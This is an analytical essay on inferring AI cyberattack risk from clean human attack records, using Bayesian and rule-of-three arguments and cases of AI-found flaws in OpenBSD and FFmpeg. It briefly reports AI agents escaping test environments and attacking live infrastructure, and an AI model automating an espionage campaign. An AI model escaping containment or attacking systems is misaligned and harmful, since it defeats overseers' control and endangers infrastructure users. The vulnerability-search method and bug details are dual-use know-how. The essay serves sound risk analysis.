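# Inferring AI attack risk from the absence of observed human attacks

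## The argument and its premises

Many computer systems have weaknesses that skilled people could apparently use to break in but, as far as anyone knows, never have. People often take this as a sign of safety, reasoning that if a weakness were as bad as it looks, someone would have attacked by now. AI models can now find and use such weaknesses too, and some analysts judge the danger from these models by the record of human attacks. Whether that record is a good guide depends on why people haven't attacked.

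In 2016, experts interviewed for The Parallax's *Why haven’t hackers taken down the power grid?* agreed that the computers controlling electricity, water and pipelines were extremely vulnerable. Dan Scali of the security firm Mandiant described bugs in the manufacturers' software, and equipment that lacked encryption and didn't check who was sending it commands. Yet hackers had never caused a power outage in the US, where squirrels and other animals caused an estimated 200 a year. The first outage on record anywhere caused by hackers had just happened in Ukraine.

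That figure of zero was for outages, not intrusions. Bryan Owen, who worked on security at a maker of industrial software, told the same reporter about an espionage campaign that had reached an industrial control network. A record that shows no attacks of one kind can still include many of another, so it matters which kind someone means.

### Basic terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a system that someone could use to do things the system's owner does not allow. An *exploit* is a working method, often a program, for using a vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability still unknown to the people who could fix it. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* explains that the name refers to the zero days those people have had to fix it.

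Attackers exploit a vulnerability *in the wild* when they use it in a real attack rather than a test or demonstration. In August 2026, for example, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in water systems, as Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*. Under its directive *BOD 22-01*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities exploited in the wild, and adds one only on reliable evidence that attackers are using it. A *latent vulnerability* is a weakness that has existed for a long time without any known attack on it. That period is its *clean record*.

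An *AI agent* is an AI model that plans and carries out many steps using tools, with little or no human direction. Attackers have already used agents of roughly this kind. According to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), Anthropic said in November 2025 that its AI model Claude had automated 80–90% of a Chinese espionage campaign.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the inference from a clean record to a low risk from AI needs five premises.

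1. Skilled people knew of the weakness.
2. Attacking would have paid.
3. Those people were willing to attack.
4. Someone would have seen an attack.

Nobody has seen one. So the weakness is hard to exploit.

5. What stopped humans would also stop AI agents.

So the risk from AI agents is low.

The argument before premise 5 works by elimination. If the weakness were easy to exploit and premises 1 to 4 were all true, somebody would have attacked and somebody would have noticed. Nobody noticed an attack, so at least one of those five conditions is false. The attack may have been infeasible, unknown to the people with the skill to carry it out, unprofitable, unwanted, or carried out unseen. Concluding that the weakness is hard to exploit requires ruling out the other four explanations, and in practice one can at best show that they are improbable.

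Infeasibility is also the only one of the five that is a fact about the system. The others are facts about attackers and onlookers, which can change while the system stays the same. They may still limit what AI agents do, but then the argument has to rest on the attackers' costs, knowledge or motives, and the weakness itself may be exploitable. Premise 5, the step from a limit on human attacks to a limit on attacks by AI agents, is called *carryover* below.

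### Five explanations of a clean record

There is good evidence that a nationwide blackout is infeasible. People who protect the grid told Axios (*Why "crashing the grid" doesn't keep cyber experts awake at night*) that there is no single grid to hack. North America has five interconnected grids, thousands of companies run the parts, and engineers have built redundancy into every level. Lesley Carhart of Dragos, an industrial security firm, said that blacking out New York alone would take nearly prohibitive effort to coordinate and would alert other regions. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a $100 billion blackout would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack on record.

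Still, the "nearly prohibitive effort" is skilled labour, which AI agents might supply. According to BlueDot Impact, the people who attacked Ukraine's grid spent more than six months inside the network preparing a 30-minute strike. Harry Thomas, co-founder of Frenos, a security company that tests AI models on planning industrial attacks, told Sabin (2026) in an interview for *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that AI "doesn't have the problem with patience". An AI agent is no more able than a person to open a safety valve that has no connection to any computer. But carryover looks much weaker if the obstacle was a shortage of patient experts. So premise 5 still needs an argument, even under the explanation that favours the conclusion.

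Premise 1 requires that people knew of particular flaws in particular controllers. Everyone in the industry knew that grid equipment was poorly secured in general, but many operators did not know everything that was running on their own networks. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers might once have needed to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it. AI agents could find flaws that no skilled person ever looked for, because they can read code and manuals that nobody would have paid a person to read.

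Other weaknesses are known but not worth anyone's time to exploit. In *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, Manheim points out that nobody is trying to hack your internet-connected alarm clock or a child's toy drone, so they can stay insecure. Manheim calls such targets "secure-by-apathy". By making each attack cheaper, AI could make it worthwhile to attack targets that would never have justified a day of a person's work.

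Some people could attack but don't want to. Richard Forno, who directed a university cybersecurity programme, told The Parallax that the Russians could shut down the US grid, but that they would then lose their means of tracking Americans. The security researcher Rob Graham, whom Schneier (2018) quotes in *What Happened to Cyber 9/11?*, thought that violent people and technical people have different motives, so those who would want to commit cyberterrorism are seldom those who can. Schneier's own answer was that there are very few terrorists. In *Where Are All the Terrorist Attacks?*, written in 2010 after a failed car bombing in New York, he pointed out that guns are easy to buy, bombs are easy to make and crowds are everywhere. Difficulty can't explain why there are so few terrorist attacks, so an absence of attacks doesn't always show that attacking is hard. An administrator of the discussion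 site LessWrong made a similar point about smaller attacks in *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked*, telling users to replace any secrets they had stored there and adding that "most people with grudges don't commit cybercrime about it".

AI could give the skill to people who have the motive, and an agent might also attack when nobody wants it to. POWER's *AI Agents* page describes incidents of the second kind, in which agents escaped from test environments and successfully attacked working infrastructure, apparently with no malicious user involved.

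Last, the attacks may have happened without being noticed or reported. In 2016 some grid operators could not observe the traffic on their own networks, and they had little incentive to report near misses. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, said that the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach of the grid, but that hackers had probably already got into infrastructure networks and were lying in wait. Five months later, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) described court records of a yearslong campaign against targets that included the Department of Energy and power companies. AI agents could increase the share of attacks that go unnoticed. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that they can already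 scout a network without necessarily setting off alerts. Premise 4 is strong for blackouts, which are hard to miss, but weak for spying and for intruders who are waiting to act.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and probably were for the grid. The absence of observed attacks is therefore poor evidence for any single one of them. Even if AI removes one obstacle, an attack may not follow, because the others remain. For example, a government with a cheap exploit still has to consider retaliation.

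### The inference in use

The best-known version of the inference is about squirrels. A website that maps animal-caused outages credits John C. Inglis, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency, with saying that "the number-one threat experienced to date by the US electrical grid is squirrels". (An editor's note to Slater's *CyberSquirrel, Enemy of the Grid* (2014) repeats the line, with the caveat that the site may only "purport" to quote him.) The security researcher Cris Thomas, known as Space Rogue, counted more than 850 outages caused by squirrels from 2013 on, according to Scripps News' *Squirrels Are Bushy-Tailed National Security Threats*. Marcus Sachs, then security chief of the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, told a conference that the body's list of high-impact threats did not include cyberattacks at all, according to Infosecurity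 Magazine's *Beware the Squirrels, Not the Hackers*.

The count accurately describes what has caused power outages so far, and a utility should consider it when deciding where to send repair crews. The line credited to Inglis also limits the claim to what has been "experienced to date". But the count is less suitable for forecasting human attacks. Squirrels' past rate is a decent guide to their future rate because they do not learn which substation matters most or coordinate attacks on many at once. The past rate of human attacks depends on why the attackers held back. Luis Corrons, a security expert whose reply appears in Infopackets' *Squirrels Dubbed Major Security Threat*, objected that one could not simply put one kind of threat ahead of the other. Thomas also argued that minor groups "don't have the money, time or motivation" for a catastrophic attack, as reported in Tom's Guide's *Worried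 About Cyberwar?*. That may well have been true, but it becomes outdated as attacks get cheaper.

In 2025, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI applied the record of human cyberattacks directly to AI. He told Transformer, for the article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, that "the base rate of damages from cyberattacks just doesn't seem all that big". The NotPetya malware, perhaps the costliest attack in history, did $10 billion of damage, and other very large attacks usually do hundreds of millions. The philosopher Carissa Véliz replied, in effect, that this is the wrong record to use. She said "there isn't a database" for language models, so people might feel safer than they are.

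The base rate seems a fair place to start. AI agents attack the same systems as people do, and the damage depends partly on backups and repair crews that stay the same whoever the attacker is. But the base rate is an average over attacks by people, so Halstead needed some reason to think AI would not change the attacks much before applying it to AI. The reason given was that serious attacks require long, varied, autonomous work, which was beyond the AI of the time. In the Frenos tests, which Sabin reported in October 2026, three of ten models built complete plans for attacking industrial systems in roughly 90% of attempts. The models used information the testers supplied, and executing a plan is a further problem. Still, the results weaken the reason for expecting AI attacks to resemble the human average.

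### The opposite habit

Some people make the opposite mistake and treat every flaw as certain to be exploited. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* quotes a classic statement of this view, that security means withstanding every possible attack, even "those unknown to the defender". This is correct for one target with one determined enemy, because if the enemy will keep trying methods until something works, the defender has to block them all.

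Herley objects that the rule cannot be true of everyone. If there are two billion internet users and, on a generous estimate, two million attackers, there are a thousand users for every attacker, so most users cannot have a persistent attacker of their own. Most users ignore most security advice and still escape regular harm. If the rule applied to everyone, it would be hard to explain why everyone isn't hacked every day. The rule also makes it impossible to set priorities, because under it a defence with one remaining hole is no better than none.

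Worst-case thinking is still appropriate where failure is intolerable. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, argues that functions which must not fail should not depend entirely on defeating AI-enabled adversaries, and that operators should ask whether they can deliver those functions with less exposure to digital networks. The CISA catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to use, and agencies must fix them. This is a sensible compromise for ordinary flaws, but it does not cover latent vulnerabilities, because a flaw is listed only after somebody has exploited it.

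By November 2026, many people in charge expected attacks. For *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security, all of whom expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. In *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, Skinner (2026) quotes Emerson Brooking, a security policy expert, who said that AI tools had given "more actors than ever" the ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities, potentially at hundreds of targets at once. This argument is better than the old maxim because it starts from a change in who can attack and does not treat the existence of a flaw as enough to expect an attack. But it does not make an attack certain. VandeHei and Allen report that the hedge fund Bridgewater was managing its money on a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year,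 which is alarming but leaves a two-in-three chance that no such attack comes. They also report that most of the outages that had frightened Americans that month seem to have come from attempts to secure systems against future attacks.

Brooking's point matters for Herley's arithmetic, which is based on numbers of people. One person with a strong enough model could run hundreds or thousands of agents in parallel, as Manheim expects, and a shortage of attackers would then protect far fewer of the two billion. But each agent would still cost money to run, and an attacker seeking profit would need to earn more from the agents than they cost.

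## How much a record without attacks can show

We can give each of premises 1 to 4 a probability and use Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how much a record without attacks should change someone's mind. Bayes' rule starts from a *prior*, which here is the probability we would give to a weakness being exploitable before looking at the record.

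### A calculation with the four premises

Suppose that a skilled person who attacks an exploitable weakness will succeed. Before the world hears of an attack, somebody has to know of the weakness, stand to gain from attacking and be willing to do it, and then somebody else has to notice. So the chance of a known attack on an exploitable weakness, *q*, is a product of four factors:

*q* = P(known) × P(paid, given known) × P(wanted, given known and paid) × P(seen, given all of these)

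Each factor has to be a probability given the ones before it, because the factors depend on each other. People often look for flaws because they expect to make money from them, so attacking probably pays more often for those who know of a flaw than for hackers in general. But if Graham is right that violent people are seldom technical, people who know how to black out a city are less likely than average to be willing to do it.

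If the weakness is not exploitable, the record is certain to be clean. If it is exploitable, the record is clean with probability 1 − *q*. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(exploitable, given a clean record) = prior × (1 − *q*) / (1 − prior × *q*)

If the prior probability that the weakness is exploitable is 50% and the four factors are 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, the product of the factors is 0.0525. The record would then be clean about 95% of the time even if the weakness were exploitable, so a clean record lowers the probability only from 50% to about 49%. If all four factors are 0.95, their product is about 0.81 and a clean record lowers the probability to about 16%.

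The same arithmetic divides the probability among the five explanations of a clean record:

| Explanation | Factors 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 | All factors 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness is not exploitable | 51% | 84% |
| It is exploitable, but nobody knew of it | 36% | 4% |
| Somebody knew, but attacking would not have paid | 8% | 4% |
| Attacking would have paid, but nobody was willing | 4% | 4% |
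| Somebody attacked, but nobody noticed | 1% | 4% |

With the lower factors, there is a 36% chance that the weakness is exploitable and has simply gone unfound, which is the case where an AI agent that reads code cheaply would matter most. (Studies of rediscovery, which measure how often separate people find the same flaw, can help to estimate that first factor.)

One low factor is enough to make the inference weak, because *q* can never be larger than the smallest of the four. Suppose the prior probability that the weakness is exploitable is 50%. If three factors are 0.95 and the other is 0.3, a clean record only lowers that probability to 43%. To lower it to 5%, all four factors would have to be about 0.987, which requires a lot of confidence about the knowledge and motives of strangers.

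The prior also matters. For some latent vulnerabilities it should be far above 50%, because a researcher has already built a working exploit in a laboratory. With a prior of 99%, a clean record leaves the probability at about 95% even when every factor is 0.95. In such cases the record tells us almost nothing about whether people could attack, though it may still be informative about whether they will.

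These factors are invented, and real ones can be much smaller. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that exploitation was detected within 90 days for only 0.6% of publicly disclosed flaws in Chinese firms' products, about half the rate for large firms elsewhere. If half of those flaws were exploitable, *q* over 90 days would be 1.2%, and a defender could learn almost nothing from three months without detected exploitation. The flaws were already public, so ignorance of them can't be the main reason *q* was so small.

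### The rule of three

So far the calculation has treated exploitability as yes or no. In practice, an exploit might work on one try in ten or one in ten thousand, and a run of failures limits how high that success rate can be.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

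(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the result, now called the rule of three, to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After 300 failures, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

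*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Surgeons at the time were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even complications. Eypasch and colleagues pointed out that a complication that hasn't occurred in a series can still occur later. A surgeon with no deaths in 30 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 10%.

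A similar limit can be calculated for a period of time. If events happen at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), which is 5% when *r* ≈ 3/*T*. So thirty years without an attack is compatible with an average of one attack per decade.

#### Which attempts count

The rule is easy to misuse because *n* should include only attempts that could have succeeded if the weakness were exploitable. These are informed attempts, made by people who knew of the weakness or used a method that might have found it. Someone who tries a list of common passwords on a water plant's controller has not tested an obscure flaw in the controller's software.

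We learn little from years without a known attack about how likely an attempt is to succeed, unless we know how many people tried. If two systems have both gone twenty years without a known attack, the yearly rule gives both the same upper limit of 0.15 attacks per year. But if skilled people made 300 informed attempts on the first system and none on the second, the record also limits the success rate to 1% for the first and sets no such limit for the second. The second system's yearly limit depends on people continuing to leave it alone. The short list of biological attacks needs the same caution, since few groups seem to have attempted one.

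Independence causes trouble too. Trying the wrong key in a lock 300 times is about as informative as trying it once. Suppose that 300 attempts on a system used ten methods, thirty times each, and that a given method either always works on this system or never does. Then *n* is really 10. For such a small number the exact formula is better than 3/*n*, and it puts the limit on the chance that a new method works at about 26%. Someone who counted 300 separate attempts would have put it at 1%. (This also assumes that the new method is no better than the old ones.)

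The value of *n* is rarely known, because most people who try to break into something and fail never tell anyone. There are exceptions. Organisations that run authorised break-in tests know how many they ran, and a *honeypot*, a decoy computer set up to attract attackers, can count the attempts made on it.

#### Frequency and severity

A limit on how often attacks happen does not limit how much damage each one could do. One attack per decade might be tolerable if it resembled the 30-minute strike on Ukraine's grid, but not if it resembled the $100 billion blackout that GovAI analysed.

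*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) shows how widely attacks can vary in the number of computers they hit. Bilge and Dumitras identified 18 zero-days that attackers had used among 11 million computers. Fifteen of the 18 hit fewer than 1,000 computers each. The Conficker worm, which used one of the other three, infected about 370,000 before anyone detected it, more than 24 times as many as those fifteen could have hit in total.

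Suppose an analyst had seen only the fifteen zero-days that stayed small. Using the exact version of the rule, the analyst would have calculated that at most about 18% of zero-days spread further. That would have been correct, since the real share was three in 18, or 17%. But nothing in the fifteen cases would have suggested an attack the size of Conficker. When a few attacks are enormous, most of the expected damage can come from a kind of event that a short record doesn't include.

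### Attacks that nobody saw

Researchers have partly measured the fourth factor, the chance that somebody notices. In a study first published in 2012, Bilge and Dumitras used data from customers of the antivirus company Symantec between 2008 and 2011. Symantec kept a history of the program files that consenting customers had downloaded, including files not yet known to be malicious. Once a flaw was public and Symantec could recognise the files that exploited it, Bilge and Dumitras could look up when those files had first appeared. If a file had appeared before the flaw was made public, somebody had been using a zero-day.

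The attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found had lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and 312 days on average. They treat these durations as lower bounds, because some of the attacks may have started before the data did. Eleven of the 18 flaws had not previously been recognised as zero-days, which means people knew about the flaws but didn't know that attackers had exploited them before disclosure.

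Somebody had noticed the remaining seven of the 18, or 39%, by other means. If this share were typical, the 43 zero-days that Symantec's analysts counted over the same years would be part of a total of about 110. In the Bayesian calculation, replacing the last 0.95 with 0.39 raises the probability that the weakness is exploitable from 16% to 40%.

The 39% figure is rough and could be quite wrong for some kinds of attack. The method examined Windows program files, and it missed most of the zero-days that the analysts already knew about, including many attacks through websites. It also could not find attacks on flaws that never became public, so 39% is probably too high as an estimate of how often anyone notices an attack.

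The latest part of a clean record is also weak evidence that no attacks occurred, because attacks can take a long time to discover. If discovery came at random with an average delay of 312 days, about 31% of the attacks that began a year ago would still be undiscovered. That average excludes attacks that nobody ever discovered.

Defenders have better tools now, and many attacks are discovered quickly. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the security firm Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before discovery, and in 52% of cases the victims found the first evidence themselves, up from 43% the year before. But the median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had been hired as IT workers. This makes sense, because an extortionist has to contact the victim to get paid, while a spy would like to stay for years.

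These figures measure how long an intruder was in a network, not how long a flaw was in secret use. In some individual cases, secret use lasted longer than the old average. In February 2026 Cisco announced a flaw in software that manages companies' wide-area networks. Australia's cyber security agency had reported it, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actor leveraged Cisco SD-WAN zero-day since 2023 (CVE-2026-20127)* (2026). Once investigators knew what to look for, Cisco's research group, Talos, found evidence of attacks going back at least three years. In January 2026, then, the flaw had no known attacks, even though attackers had been using it since 2023. Also in February 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in a Dell backup product that attackers had apparently exploited since mid-2024, according to ThaiCERT's *APT Group Exploits Dell Zero-Day Vulnerability to Breach VMware Systems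 Since Mid-2024* (2026).

Attacks are also much easier to detect on some devices than on others. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) count the zero-days that Google's threat researchers know attackers used in 2025, including 14 in *edge devices*, such as routers and security appliances that connect an organisation's network to the internet. They think 14 is too low, because most edge devices can't run the software that detects intruders on ordinary computers. A clean record for a router should therefore count for less than a clean record for an office laptop.

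A decline in observed attacks can be hard to interpret. Web browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in that count, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues conclude that efforts to harden browsers are working, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding, which might account for part of the drop. Either change would reduce the number of observed attacks, so the count alone can't distinguish between them. Other evidence could, such as how much longer a skilled tester now needs to build a working browser exploit.

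### What "no evidence of exploitation" means

Companies often announce a security flaw and add that they have no evidence of exploitation. This may mean that investigators searched good records and found nothing. It may also mean that the records no longer covered the relevant period, or that nobody searched. The more likely investigators were to find an attack if one had happened, the more reassuring the statement is.

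When a security advisory doesn't mention attacks, readers can't safely conclude that there were none. On 19 November 2026, Broadcom fixed a severe flaw in vCenter, its software for managing virtual machines, and its advisory did not mention attacks. *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* (Markovic, 2026) reported the next day that a suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting the flaw since at least early September, more than two months before the fix.

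Missing logs are a common problem. Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), in *Another BRICKSTORM*, describe a campaign by suspected Chinese spies who installed a hidden program, BRICKSTORM, on devices that security teams seldom monitor. The intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Kutscher notes that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so when they discover an intrusion of that length, their logs cover less than the last quarter of it and leave out the break-in. In many cases the investigators could not work out how the intruders had got in. In at least one case the intruders had used a zero-day. A weakness can therefore have no recorded attacks even after investigators have discovered an intrusion that exploited it.

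Investigators can also blame the wrong flaw. Attacks on Zyxel network switches appeared to exploit a known flaw that already had a patch, but the attackers had used an unknown one, according to Arghire (2026), in *Zyxel Switch Hacks Blamed on Patched Flaw Actually Exploited a Zero-Day*. Other attackers tamper with the evidence. Cisco Talos lists emptied and truncated logs among the signs that the group behind the Cisco attacks has been in a system. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese Hackers Quietly Used Low-Severity ESXi Logging Flaw as Zero-Day*, describes a flaw that only lets someone with administrator rights act without leaving a log entry. Its severity rating was low, presumably because it doesn't let anyone in, but using it can make other flaws appear less exploited than they were.

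Public catalogues of exploited flaws share these problems, and their dates can also be much later than the first attacks. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected the evidence for 3,758 flaws with recorded exploitation. For 2,401 of them, the earliest date of exploitation was the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Only 875 had a first detection by a honeypot or similar sensor. Catalogues also often add old flaws in bulk, so 1,041 of the dates fall on days when a catalogue was launched or a backlog was imported. The attacks on those flaws had begun earlier, often by years. Using these dates to measure how long the flaws went unattacked would therefore give periods that are too long.

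Records can also overstate attacks. In the first version of the same dataset, 40% of the supposed exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code, which need not involve an attack. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. Still, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy state explicitly that a flaw may have been exploited even if there is no evidence of it.

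#### Intruders who wait

A record without attacks reveals least about intruders who gain access and then do nothing visible. Volt Typhoon, a group the US government links to China, had kept access to some American victims' networks for at least five years, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint government advisory, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. After US authorities moved against the group's hacking network, it quietly built another. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, describes new research that traces this operation over three years. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the group used a constantly changing set of hijacked devices to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure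 networks.

A count of blackouts would include none of this. In terms of the four premises, people knew of the weaknesses, thought them worth using, were willing to use them and succeeded, and the only step left was to decide to do damage.

Waiting also undermines the 3/*T* rule, which assumes a constant rate of attack. If intruders are holding their access for a war or a crisis, thirty years without an attack are not much better than five as a guide to the first year of a war, because all those years are quiet for the same reason. The damage could then come in many networks at once. Malware can also be set to wait automatically. One copy of BRICKSTORM that Yoder and colleagues recovered had a timer that kept it from contacting its control server until a date months away. The intruders had installed it after the victim began investigating them, and an inspection of network traffic before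 that date would not have caught it contacting the server.

### Carrying the limit over to AI agents

If a human record does yield a limit, there is a simple way to carry it over to AI agents:

limit on AI successes = limit on human successes × (AI attempts ÷ human attempts) × (AI success rate ÷ human success rate)

Suppose people made 300 informed, independent attempts and all of them failed. The upper limit on their success rate is then 1%, or three expected successes in 300 attempts. If AI agents make 10,000 attempts and are exactly as good as the people were, the human record is consistent with up to 100 expected successes by the agents. If the agents succeed only a tenth as often as people, the limit is 10.

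The same multiplication works on yearly rates. Twenty years without an attack give a limit of 0.15 per year. With 33 times as many attempts per year and equal skill, the limit becomes five per year. The human limit covers only successes that somebody would have noticed, so it also has to be adjusted for detection. If people notice half of all successful attacks, the limit on all successes is twice as high, and the 10,000 attempts could produce 200 successes.

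Saying that the record "allows" 100 successes means only that it can't rule them out at the 95% level. The likely number may be far smaller. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism beyond the 5% level. If an analyst multiplies worst cases for the human success rate, the number of AI attempts and the agents' relative skill, the product will be much more extreme than any one of them.

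*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* similarly objects that using 95% limits to be on the safe side can backfire when those limits go into further calculations, and says "it is better to be candid than conservative". The alternative is to state a prior and carry the full range of possibilities through those calculations.

This can change the answer enormously. Take the same 300 failures and the next 10,000 attempts, with no change in skill:

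- Someone who began by thinking that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely should now expect about 33 successes, and a 97% chance of at least one.
- Someone who began with a 50% belief that the attack was impossible, and otherwise agreed with the first person, should put the chance of any success at about 0.3%. Most of the possible success rates would have produced a success within 300 tries, so the failures are strong evidence of impossibility.
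- Someone who began with a 50% belief that the attack was impossible, and thought that otherwise it would work one time in 10,000, should put the chance at about 31%. For this person, 300 failures were to be expected either way.

All three have seen the same record, but they disagree about whether the attack might be impossible and how often it would work if it were possible. To settle that, someone has to examine the system, for example to find out whether the safety valve is connected to a computer.

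#### When the multiplication is invalid

The formula gives no answer when nobody made an informed attempt, which is the case for every weakness that no skilled person has looked at. It would require dividing by zero human attempts, and the upper limit on the human success rate is then 100% anyway.

Scaling up the human limit to estimate how often AI agents succeed is also unreliable when agents use methods that people didn't. If people failed because nobody had time to read a million lines of code, their failures are a poor guide to agents that do read them. An analyst can still multiply the human limit by a ratio of agent to human success rates, but the human record gives no reason to choose a ratio of 2 over 200. Multiplying a 1% human limit by 200 gives a success rate of 200%, which is impossible, so the formula fails when the ratio is too large.

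Agents' attempts may also be far from independent. If 10,000 copies of one model try the same method on the same software, nearly all or nearly none will succeed. A 1% limit then allows a 1% chance of 10,000 successes. The average is still 100, but a defender would need to prepare for this very differently than for a steady series of break-ins.

The first success can also change the odds for everyone after it. A defender who notices may fix the flaw, and then 100 is too many. Or other attackers may copy the exploit. Bilge and Dumitras found that once a zero-day became public, the volume of attacks using it rose by as much as 100,000 times. The old success rate doesn't apply to these later attempts, because the weakness no longer has a clean record.

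The multiplication is most trustworthy when agents do what people were already doing, only more often. One example is trying common passwords on many unrelated accounts, since the speed of guessing has little effect on the share of accounts with a bad password. With enough human attempts, the result can even be reassuring. If people had made 100,000 informed and varied attempts on a weakness and failed every time, the expected number of successes from 10,000 equally skilled attempts by AI agents would be at most 0.3. But for most latent vulnerabilities, nobody has counted the failures.

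## Whether skilled attackers had found the weakness

Premise 1 of the argument is that skilled people knew of the weakness. This may be false even for software that experts have reviewed for decades. In 2026, AI models found serious flaws in some of the most closely examined software in the world, and several of the flaws were more than fifteen years old.

### Where expert attention goes

Few people can find a serious flaw in mature software and turn it into an exploit, and those people choose their targets. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek argues in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that "a scarcity of elite attention", as well as good engineering, has protected everyone else. As an example, Ptacek says the best exploit developers once knew a surprising amount about how programs draw letters on a screen. Font code has no special role in security, but it is complicated, it handles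 data from strangers, and it helped these developers break into web browsers. Browser exploits are valuable and prestigious, so people were willing to learn about fonts to get them.

Hardly anyone makes that effort for a printer. According to Ptacek, many important parts of less glamorous software have never even been tested with a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes.

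Attention is also uneven within a single program. Flaws tend to be outside the obvious security code, such as the part that stores passwords. To find one, a reviewer has to follow outside data through whatever parts of the program handle it, and nobody has time to follow every route. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) reports that experts who audited the web programming language PHP for two months in 2024 concentrated on the most critical parts because their budget was limited. Experts may therefore have reviewed a program even though nobody has carefully read the part with the flaw.

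Ptacek's evidence is mostly experience and conversations with other veterans. Some of them had run simple AI agents over software they had already examined, and the agents found handfuls of severe flaws that the veterans had missed. This evidence is anecdotal, but it bears directly on premise 1 because skilled people had looked in the right place.

One researcher whom Ptacek admires objected that agents will find only variations on well-documented kinds of flaw, and that many techniques have never been written down. That may limit what agents can do, but it doesn't support premise 1, because human experts could have found such variations if they had had the time.

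### The Mythos Preview search

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it initially made available to only about 50 organisations, according to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they had used it to search for unknown flaws. The method was simple:

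1. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer.
2. The model ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs.
3. Many copies of the model each started from a different file, with a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."
4. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions, and reported a flaw or said there was none.
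5. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

The ranking put the most promising files first, but the search could continue down the list to files that a human expert would probably have skipped.

The oldest flaw found was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which ranges of data have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked the end of each reported range but not the start, an omission that is normally harmless. A second bug could crash the machine, but only if a range started both below a gap and above everything the receiver had already acknowledged. No number can meet both conditions, so a reviewer who noticed the second bug could reasonably have dismissed it.

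However, these numbers return to zero after about four billion, and OpenBSD's comparison gave wrong answers when two of them were about two billion apart. OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could set it to a number that far away. That number passed both tests, and the machine crashed.

The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on, was similar. FFmpeg numbered the slices of each video frame and also used 65,535 to mean "no slice here yet". Real frames have only a handful of slices, so the two meanings never clashed. But an attacker could build a frame with 65,536 slices, which would make FFmpeg write data outside the memory it had set aside. Researchers had tested FFmpeg with millions of random files, but a random file is very unlikely to have that many slices in one frame. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite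 in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability.

Neither flaw would obviously have been very valuable to an attacker. The one in OpenBSD lets an attacker crash machines but not take them over. Carlini and colleagues think the one in FFmpeg would be hard to exploit at all, so someone may have found it years ago and decided not to pursue it.

Other discoveries are better evidence that attackers had missed something useful. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) reports that Carlini also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel, including one that had been there for 23 years. Carlini said of this type of flaw, "I have never found one of these in my life before."

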